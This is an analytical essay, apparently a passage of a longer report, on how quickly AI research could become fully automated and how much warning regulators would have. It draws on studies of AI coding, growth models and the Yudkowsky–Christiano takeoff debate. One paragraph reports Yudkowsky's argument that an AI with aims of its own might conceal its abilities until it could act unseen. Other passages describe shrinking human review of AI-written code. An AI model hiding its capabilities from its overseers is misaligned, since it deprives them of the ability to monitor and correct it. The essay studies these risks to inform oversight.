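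The other version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though computing power got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not easily replace them with researchers. This version estimates an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same spending because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose.

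Neither estimate is very reliable. The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so that estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount, and the headcounts include product and operations staff.

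The baseline result is also less secure than it looks. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating computing prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the second result is qualitatively different because it is below one.

There may be ways around the bottleneck. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. This helps less if experiments have to grow with the largest models, because the same algorithms let companies train those models with more effective compute. Learning more from small experiments would also help, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. But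 AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the largest models grew.

If near-frontier experiments are irreplaceable, AI could take over everything people do in a laboratory without speeding up research much. That would still be full automation, since removing the people would barely slow the work. So an ordinary pace of progress is poor evidence that full automation is far away.

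### What happened when AI took over coding

Software companies have already automated much of their coding, so they are a partial test of whether output lags behind activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before adding it to the product.

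The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests, and the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Under the bottleneck formula, output would rise tenfold if AI did 90% of the whole job at unlimited speed. A 2.09-fold gain corresponds to AI doing 52% of the job at that speed. The comparison is rough because the pull requests also got larger. Spending per developer on the main AI coding tool rose much faster, about twentyfold in nine months.

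The 2.09 figure comes from a simple before-and-after comparison. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months, the gain from AI was about 1.5-fold. They consider even this closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company placed no limits on spending and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

Human review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company responded mainly by letting AI do more reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, though that measure would miss many kinds of defect.

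This matters for warning because research at an AI laboratory could speed up suddenly, without any new AI ability, if management decided that people should check less of the work. AI developers' public code shows some signs of reduced checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI and typically a smaller share of those with one, although that gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. For contributors it calls "fleet operators", who presumably run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

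In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer exactly one year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with undetected AI users. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

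| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more code does little to replace human effort. At that elasticity, if a 1% rise in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5% and human effort there stays the same, even unlimited code raises that output by no more than 26%.

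The model also implies that a tool affects final output more the later in the chain it is used, because its gains pass through fewer human bottlenecks. If AI research works the same way, a system that can judge which results to trust would speed it up more than another large improvement in coding. Observers should therefore track which tasks AI takes over as well as how many.

Activity counts can be even further removed from useful output than releases are. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost twenty times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that this does not show how much more usable software exists. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

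### From ordinary software to AI research

AI research shares the features that produced this lag. Much of the work starts as code, and people still have to decide what to build and whether it works. I expect the same pattern in an AI lab, but not the same numbers.

The lag could be shorter for several reasons. An AI company can use a better training method as soon as it trusts the results, without having to find users as a new app does. Many research results also come with a clear measure of success. The software studies partly reflect older tools, since the developers in the GitHub study adopted theirs by the end of 2025 and the company data stop in April 2026. As AI gets better at reviewing and testing, fewer human stages will remain to limit the gains. A 30% rise in releases may also understate the growth in useful software, because each release counts once however much it contains.

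Computing power, however, limits AI research more than it limits ordinary software development. A developer can usually test a change to an app on an ordinary computer, but a researcher may need thousands of chips to learn whether a change to a language model works at full scale. An AI laboratory could automate its coding and reviewing more completely than any company in these studies and still spend weeks waiting for a training run to finish.

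## How the feedback loop shortens the end of the ramp

In Davidson's model, better AI adds research labour, which in turn makes better AI. This feedback loop can run fast when the improvements are in software. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

Most technologies have a loop like this. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. In AI research the loop gets stronger during the ramp, because each software advance speeds up a larger part of the work that leads to the next one.

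### Why early progress is a poor guide

Suppose a laboratory goes from 20% to 100% of its research tasks automated in eight steps of ten percentage points. Each step would take people six months without AI, so the whole ramp would take them 48 months. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, then by the bottleneck formula research runs 1.25 times as fast when 20% of tasks are automated and ten times as fast at 90%. The first step then takes 4.8 months, the fourth takes three months, and the last takes 18 days. The laboratory gets from 20% to 60% in 15.6 months and reaches 100% six months later.

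An observer at the 60% mark who expects the second half to last as long as the first would overestimate the remaining time by a factor of 2.6. Extrapolating from the latest step is more accurate, but it still gives an estimate of twelve months when only six remain. If regulators need nine months to see the 60% figure and believe it, they will accept it three months after full automation.

This example doesn't account for research getting harder. Researchers can find each idea only once, and Tadepalli notes that they have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The table shows what happens if each step needs more research than the one before.

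| Extra research needed at each step | Months from 20% to 60% | Months from 60% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 6.0 |
| 15% more | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| 30% more | 22.9 | 23.1 |

At 30%, the two effects cancel out and the halves are equally long. If research gets harder faster than that, the second half is longer. Whether early progress leads people to overestimate their warning time therefore depends on which effect is stronger.

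### Returns to research effort

Economists describe this contest with a growth equation. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour:

*increase in A per unit of time = A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, doubling labour doubles progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further gains get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth rate that the same amount of labour can achieve.

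With a fixed human staff, *E* stays the same and percentage growth fades. Once AI does all the research, *E* depends on *A*. If better software halves the computing power needed to run a model, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If it makes training cheaper instead, the laboratory gets more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this adds just as much research labour, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases *E* = *k* × *A*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives:

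*percentage growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)*

The growth rate rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ ÷ β, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1, even though AI does all the research. In this model, a machine able to design better machines would bring about an intelligence explosion only if *r* is above 1, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it would "unquestionably" do so.

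Researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing how fast the quality of algorithms grew with how fast the research effort behind it grew, as in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If quality grew faster, *r* was probably above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, only the last of which lies entirely above 1.

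The most serious potential source of bias in these estimates is probably the rapid growth in computing power over the same period. Some algorithms give large gains only at large scale, so part of the apparent improvement in software may have depended on having more chips. This would make the estimates too high for a loop that has to run on a roughly fixed stock of chips, which is the situation *r* is supposed to describe.

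Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out gains from later training and from the tools built around a model. More capable AI researchers may also be worth more than the equation assumes, if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one.

The measure of labour could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in a subfield, which leaves out work in neighbouring fields that contributed to progress. The estimates also use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its trained models run.

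### The seventeen-month example

To calculate how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes about 76% as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. Research reaches ten times its starting speed after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take:

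*4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

The first three doublings take 10.5 months, the next three take 4.6, and the last three take 2. Someone who timed the first doubling and multiplied by nine would expect the whole process to last more than 40 months.

The calculation starts at full automation and assumes that no shortage of computing power or data slows progress. It also assumes that *r* stays constant while software quality improves about 500-fold. The example is cautious in one respect, because the first doubling happens at today's pace, whereas Eth and Davidson expect the much larger AI workforce to speed up research soon after full automation.

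The result also depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, but growth models usually cap λ at 1. With Davidson's earlier value of 0.7 and the same *r*, each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and research would take about 32 months to reach ten times its starting speed, so the 17-month figure is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

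### Partial automation and the strength of the loop

During the ramp, people still do part of the research, so software that is 1% better adds less than 1% to research labour. If that 1% adds *w*%, the condition for acceleration becomes λ × *w* > β, or *w* > 1 ÷ *r*. With *r* at 1.2, *w* has to be above 0.83, and with *r* at 1.9, above 0.53. The value of *w* differs from the share of tasks automated, because if people are the bottleneck, AI could do 90% of the tasks and *w* could still be close to zero.

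Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors estimated how strong the loop currently is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether it could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", which would continue even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1*

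They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to that score. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple research effort, so each point has to add about 15%.

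Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of this period found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which would be a gain of about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues consider that estimate very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point if spread over the same 16 points.

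The loop therefore seems to have had at most about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. A loop of that strength would still speed up research, because each 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to another 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. At 80% strength the total would be 5%, and at 90% it would be 10%. These gains take time to build up, but the loop can shorten the ramp considerably without becoming self-sustaining. As its strength approaches 100%, a small error in measuring that strength changes the total more.

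The loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points probably understates the productivity gain from the latest point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Some estimates put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would then be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are growing more than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

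An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with new model designs. Early on, an observer could find it hard to tell a growth spurt from the start of an intelligence explosion.

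### How fast the human share has to shrink

In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. The model gives no particular share at which the explosion begins. It requires AI to become capable of more tasks and each chip to produce more research on the tasks already automated. The human tasks become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the laboratory spreads the same computing power across more tasks if only capability improves.

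Tadepalli calculates a return for each requirement, and both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion to occur. The central estimate for capability, based partly on METR's time horizons, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

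Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so an observer who only counts automated tasks could miss the change that matters most. Published estimates of efficiency progress also differ by a factor of ten. The model omits shortages of computing power for training or experiments, so the 49% is not an overall probability of an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project divides the end of the ramp into stages, starting with an automated coder, followed by a superhuman AI researcher and then still more capable systems. Human researchers still set the pace in the first stage but not in the second, so a government that waits for the second stage before preparing will start after that period has ended.

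### Loops through chips and money

Beyond the software loop, AI can also design better chips, help build more of them, and earn money that pays for further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these feedback loops together. In the model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

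Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration could sustain one together. In the simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the sum of the loops' strengths must exceed 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the loops through revenue, computing power and data would together need to contribute more than 0.4. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, so those loops may contribute little in the last months of a short ramp.

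Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research but automates only 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. Hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Real growth would hit limits before then, but the simulation suggests that little automation may be needed elsewhere once software research is fully automated.

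Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software loop is the least likely to sustain itself, but it would leave the least time to react because it doesn't require building a factory first.

### How long each round takes

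The growth equations treat progress as continuous, but AI companies improve their models in rounds. They develop a model, use it in research, and then develop the next one. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the *generation time* and argues that it largely determines how extreme an intelligence explosion can become.

In the seventeen-month example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. But Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can currently take three months or more. If every run took three months, a company could complete only five in 17 months. Fitting nine doublings into five runs would require software to improve about 3.5-fold with each new model. A larger AI workforce might achieve that, but it could not use the improvements it found until the next model was ready.

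Ord shows that if rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite in a finite time. For that, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. For example, if the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, an endless series of them would fit into four years.

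He thinks the rounds likely have a minimum length, and describes how an explosion might then unfold. Progress first accelerates as AI takes over research and the rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress may settle at a constant but much higher percentage rate. Eventually it levels off as further improvements run out.

A company can shorten the rounds by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using more efficient algorithms to make new training runs shorter. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds could allow progress to keep accelerating. Ord adds that an AI system can redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model improves. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would limit progress.

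Adding AI researchers also cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI gives this as a reason an explosion could come later than the usual model predicts. This limit applies most strongly after full automation, when the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the human workforce ever did.

These limits make the most extreme acceleration less likely, but they do not guarantee much warning. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year. Long training runs would give a laboratory some time to examine each model before using it to build the next one, though the jump between models could be larger.

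Ord also doubts that measurements during the ramp could show whether an explosion has begun. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would be accelerating, but those figures would not show where it was heading, because that depends on how returns and generation times change later. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

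## How the last step could come abruptly

The feedback loop makes each stage of automation shorter than the last, but the stages still come in order, and a close observer could follow them. Full automation could also come abruptly, for reasons that have little to do with the loop. AI systems might become reliable enough to work without supervision, or gain a single ability that many tasks require. Researchers might find a new kind of algorithm whose progress isn't captured by measurements of today's systems. Or a company might suddenly start using a much better model.

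### Reliability and the end of supervision

An AI agent that runs an experiment has to get many things right in a row, such as loading the right data, choosing the right settings and saving the right results. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake spoils the result, then:

*chance of completing n steps = pⁿ*

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
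|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step by less than one percentage point can turn it from one that usually fails at a 100-step task into one that usually succeeds.

An increase in reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step could be enough to end supervision. Suppose a researcher needs a day to check a 100-step experiment, and acting on a wrong result wastes ten days. At 99% per step, 63% of the results are wrong, so she checks every one, because leaving them unchecked would waste an average of 6.3 days per experiment. At 99.9%, the average waste is slightly less than a day, so checking takes more time than it saves. By then checking may be most of what people still do. If people account for 20% of the original research time and spend three-quarters of that on checking, dropping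 the checks cuts the human share to 5%. This raises the maximum speed-up in the bottleneck formula from fivefold to twentyfold.

But the gain in reliability need not be sudden. Going from 99% to 99.9% means making a tenth as many mistakes. If the error rate halves every four months, that improvement takes about 13 months, and the success rate on 100-step tasks rises through 61%, 78% and 88% on the way. Tasks also differ in length. At the same pace, agents would reach 90% on 1,000-step tasks more than two years after they reached it on ten-step tasks, so people would stop checking short tasks well before they stopped checking long ones.

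An observer could also anticipate the change. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time can complete a 69-step task half the time, but it can complete only a ten-step task 90% of the time. METR usually quotes its time horizons at a 50% success rate, so in this example the quoted horizon would reach a given task length about eleven months before agents could complete tasks of that length 90% of the time.

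Researchers have argued over a similar pattern in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, such as adding three-digit numbers. Scores stayed near zero over a wide range of training compute and then rose sharply, so extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) traced much of the sharpness to the scoring. An answer counts as right only if every digit is right, which produces the same *pⁿ* curve. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

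Because mistakes per step decline smoothly, someone who measures them can forecast when whole tasks will start to succeed. But a laboratory can't do much with a result that is nine-tenths correct, so the all-or-nothing score determines when supervision ends.

### One ability that many tasks share

Real mistakes don't follow this arithmetic exactly. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 99.9% per step, even though it is no better at the steps themselves. If another agent gets each of 99 steps right 99.99% of the time, but correctly decides whether to trust a surprising result only 40% of the time, it completes the task just under 40% of the time, and better coding would barely help. In both cases a single ability determines the outcome, and many tasks may depend on the same ability.

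AI systems might take over a large block of research tasks within a short time if they gained an ability that all those tasks require, even if the share automated had barely moved for a year. Research judgement is the obvious candidate, since people use it to choose a question, design an experiment and decide when to give up. Learning on the job is another. A new employee gradually learns which tools break and what the team has already tried. A model that retains nothing between projects needs a person to supply that knowledge for every task.

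In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a researcher at a leading AI company argued that human time no longer limits progress once models pass a certain threshold. One requirement for passing it is that a model can evaluate and rank its own answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could wipe out humanity, thinks human evolution shows that such jumps are possible. He argues this in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of their effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so the remaining difference in design must be fairly small. Yet brains that evolved to chip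 hand axes and outwit rivals turned out to be able to build nuclear reactors. A small change in design can therefore bring new abilities in many fields at once.

Yudkowsky argues that even if a slightly worse system always comes first, it may come only days or hours earlier, or have no comparable effect. For example, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction dies out, but in an almost identical reactor where the ratio is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations.

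He adds that an AI system with aims of its own might hide its abilities. If it could conceal only 95% of what it was doing, it would have good reason to do nothing suspicious. Once it could conceal everything, it could act on those aims. Its operators would have seen no gradual change in its behaviour, even though its ability to hide had grown gradually.

Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument by pointing out that evolution was not selecting for technology. AI developers, however, try to make their systems useful, so he expects them to build in general abilities as early as they can, while those abilities are still weak. Yudkowsky replies that this shows only that AI could take a smoother path than evolution did. Ngo criticises Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but says that writing the critique moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast change.

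AI systems already have some judgement, since they can sometimes predict better than experts which of two ideas will score higher. How abruptly they automate the remaining research tasks depends largely on how much those tasks differ in the judgement they require. Steady improvement will automate the tasks one after another if they need widely different amounts, but will automate most of them at nearly the same time if most need about the same amount. In the second case, the share of tasks automated would give little warning, but testing AI systems' judgement directly could give a good deal.

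### A new kind of algorithm

Language models might gain both reliability and judgement through further training. But Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks they will level off before they become truly dangerous. Byrnes expects both the decisive advance and the real threat to come from algorithms that work more like the brain. These would use actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another learns to predict how well they will turn out.

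In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) returns to a scenario that people in the field often discussed a decade or two ago. In it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within months, weeks or even days, using very little computing power.

Weaker versions of such a system might attract little notice. A language model learns by imitating text that people wrote, so even a mediocre one picks up something useful. A system that has to work things out for itself may be of little use until it nearly matches people. Byrnes thinks about 30 person-years of research might separate an early version from superintelligence. If the work could be divided neatly among 60 researchers, they would finish it in six months. They would not have to wait for new data centres, because companies have already built enormous ones for language models.

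If he is right, the automated share of AI research is the wrong thing to watch. It could stay at 70% for years while language models levelled off, and then a different kind of system could do all the work within months. Compute-centric models would also fail to predict this, because they are based on the assumption that progress continues along the path of today's systems. The useful warning signs would be small experimental results that few people outside a specialised field would think important.

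One reason for doubt is that the last new design, the transformer, took years to matter. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT-3 followed three years later, after developers had learned to train such models at a much larger scale. Byrnes can reply that much of that time went into scaling up, which his algorithm would hardly need. Christiano also expects any newcomer to face an industry that has invested trillions of dollars in research, which would make it harder for a small team to leap ahead with an idea others have missed.

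Language models would probably help search for new algorithms too. If they were already doing most AI research, they might find the brain-like design themselves. People would then have seen automation increase gradually before the new algorithm arrived. Byrnes's scenario gives the least warning if language models level off well before they do most AI research and a small group discovers the algorithm without much help from them.

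### Models that go to work in a day

Even if ability improves smoothly, users receive it in jumps. A company may train a model for months, then have thousands of copies at work within a day of finishing. Suppose again that error rates halve every four months and that the current model completes 37% of its 100-step tasks. If the company introduces a new model every four months, the next one will complete 61%, but if it waits a year, the next one will complete 88%.

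How large a step looks depends on what people compare it with. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's coding model Codex had appeared one day at a surprisingly high level. He said he was comparing it with coding assistants already released, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano replied that such models improve smoothly as developers make them larger, and that the first demonstration was weak enough to be almost useless. He thought that developers usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would be a very big deal, and that this timing is what matters.

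This is more reassuring about the early stages of automation than about the last ones. Under the bottleneck formula, a model that raises the automated share of research from 20% to 29% barely changes the pace of research, but one that raises it from 90% to 99% can make research up to ten times faster.

A smooth trend limits each step to the progress made between models. A company that trains a model for six months can test partly trained versions along the way, so the model should not surprise its own staff by more than a few months' worth of progress. People outside see the step only when the company releases or describes the model. Staff also need time to hand over their work to a new model, which spreads its effect over weeks or months.

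Willingness to use AI for research can change faster than AI's ability to do it. Christiano thought a sudden acceleration very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. Take the hypothetical laboratory that could automate 80% of its tasks but had handed over only 50%. If a competitor pulled ahead, the laboratory's managers could hand over much of the difference by changing its policy. Outsiders tracking actual use would see a jump, but they would have known it was possible if they had also tracked capability.

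### The case that weaker versions come first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a general argument against jumps. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI before anybody builds extremely powerful AI. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect, so the world would already be changing quickly when the most powerful systems arrived. Christiano therefore predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

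He also applied the argument to full automation. He expects that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will be improving its output only modestly, so their departure will change little. This holds only if AI labour is a good substitute for scarce human judgement. If it is a poor substitute, people slow the whole process until they leave, as in the bottleneck formula.

Yudkowsky objects that a gradual handover is not how horses disappeared from transport or how people lost their place in Go. But cars replaced horses from outside, as Go programs overtook human players, rather than starting out by sharing the pulling with horses and gradually doing more of it. In AI laboratories, people and AI systems already share the work, so the two examples fit Byrnes's scenario better than the gradual handover under way now.

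The record since 2021 also favours Christiano on one point. He predicted that bad coding assistants, followed by slightly less bad ones, would speed up coding very significantly before AI could transform the world. Coding has developed roughly as he predicted. This is weaker evidence about research judgement, which is harder to train.

Gradual progress can still be fast. In the exchange, Christiano imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings after the first take one year in total. Regulators who waited for the first doubling before preparing would have less than a year left.

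Even Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, put the probability of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A fast takeoff here means that output doubles within one year without first completing a doubling over four years.

Yudkowsky doubts that a visible period of rapid change would help much even if one came. Christiano predicts in his essay that everyone will probably be "freaking out" by then. Yudkowsky points to Covid, when governments were alarmed but did not scramble to build more vaccine factories, and regulators kept to their usual pace.

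### Constant pressure on one job

Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, gives a reason to expect smooth progress in automating AI research specifically. Every serious AI company is trying to automate its own research, so companies take easy gains almost as soon as they become possible, and a delay usually means that the next task is hard. None of these companies has neglected AI research. One that had done so for years might suddenly make up a lot of ground by turning its attention there.

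AI companies focus less on automating other occupations, because doing so does not help them build better AI. Paleka expects that, for a year or two, publicly available models will perform well below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research. Companies would then automate those tasks quickly, so a teacher or novelist would experience a more abrupt change than an AI researcher. Most voters and legislators may therefore see little change in their own work while the automation of AI research is already well advanced.

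The argument is strongest for tasks that companies know how to train models to do. Paleka lists turning instructions into code, running experiments, finding bugs and spotting odd results in data. Companies can generate many examples of these tasks with clear measures of success, or record their own researchers doing them. Training models to judge ideas is harder, because the evidence is sparse and arrives long after the idea. Constant pressure might produce little progress on this skill for years, then a lot once somebody finds a method that works. Paleka does not claim to know whether automation will be smooth throughout.

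He also thinks companies can gain a lot for now by combining people and AI systems instead of having the AI work alone. A company that shortened each researcher's wait between having an idea and seeing the result could speed up its research considerably while its models still failed at whole projects. Tests of unaided AI would then understate how much AI had already sped up the company's research.

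### How often technologies have jumped

Past technologies give a rough idea of how common abrupt jumps are. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gathered possible examples from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. The researchers chose measures for each example, such as the amount of cotton a person could gin in a day, and collected historical data. They expressed the size of a jump as the number of years the previous trend would have needed to produce the same gain.

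Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once. Another five produced between ten and a hundred years' worth.

Transatlantic travel suggests that large jumps come when a different kind of machine takes over the record. AI Impacts (2015) counts the first non-stop flight, in 1919, as 351 years of progress, and the R-7 intercontinental missile, in 1957, as about 500. The ship *Oregon*, in 1884, and the Lockheed Constellation aircraft, in 1945, improved on existing kinds of machine and added only 10 and 25 years. Columbus's second voyage is an exception, at 1,465 years, but there were hardly any earlier crossings from which to calculate a trend. If AI follows the same pattern, a new kind of algorithm is more likely to produce a very large jump than another improvement to language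 models.

The ten large jumps do not show how often to expect one, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a list of 50 technologies and estimates that between 8% and 24% of them had a big jump. For a technology that ever has one, the post puts the chance at about 1% a year. It is difficult to judge by eye whether a technology jumped. AI Impacts had examined eight of the same technologies and found jumps in only three, though the post considered nearly all eight plausible cases of a big jump.

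If the chance of a jump is 1% a year, a five-year ramp has about a 5% chance of containing one, close to the 6% Davidson gave for a jump worth more than ten years of progress. This estimate is a weak guide to AI research, since most of the technologies it is based on did not help improve themselves. It also leaves out changes that look smooth on a graph but happen too quickly for anyone to respond.

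### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI research and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI systems first help with programming, then work more independently and eventually make scientific discoveries.

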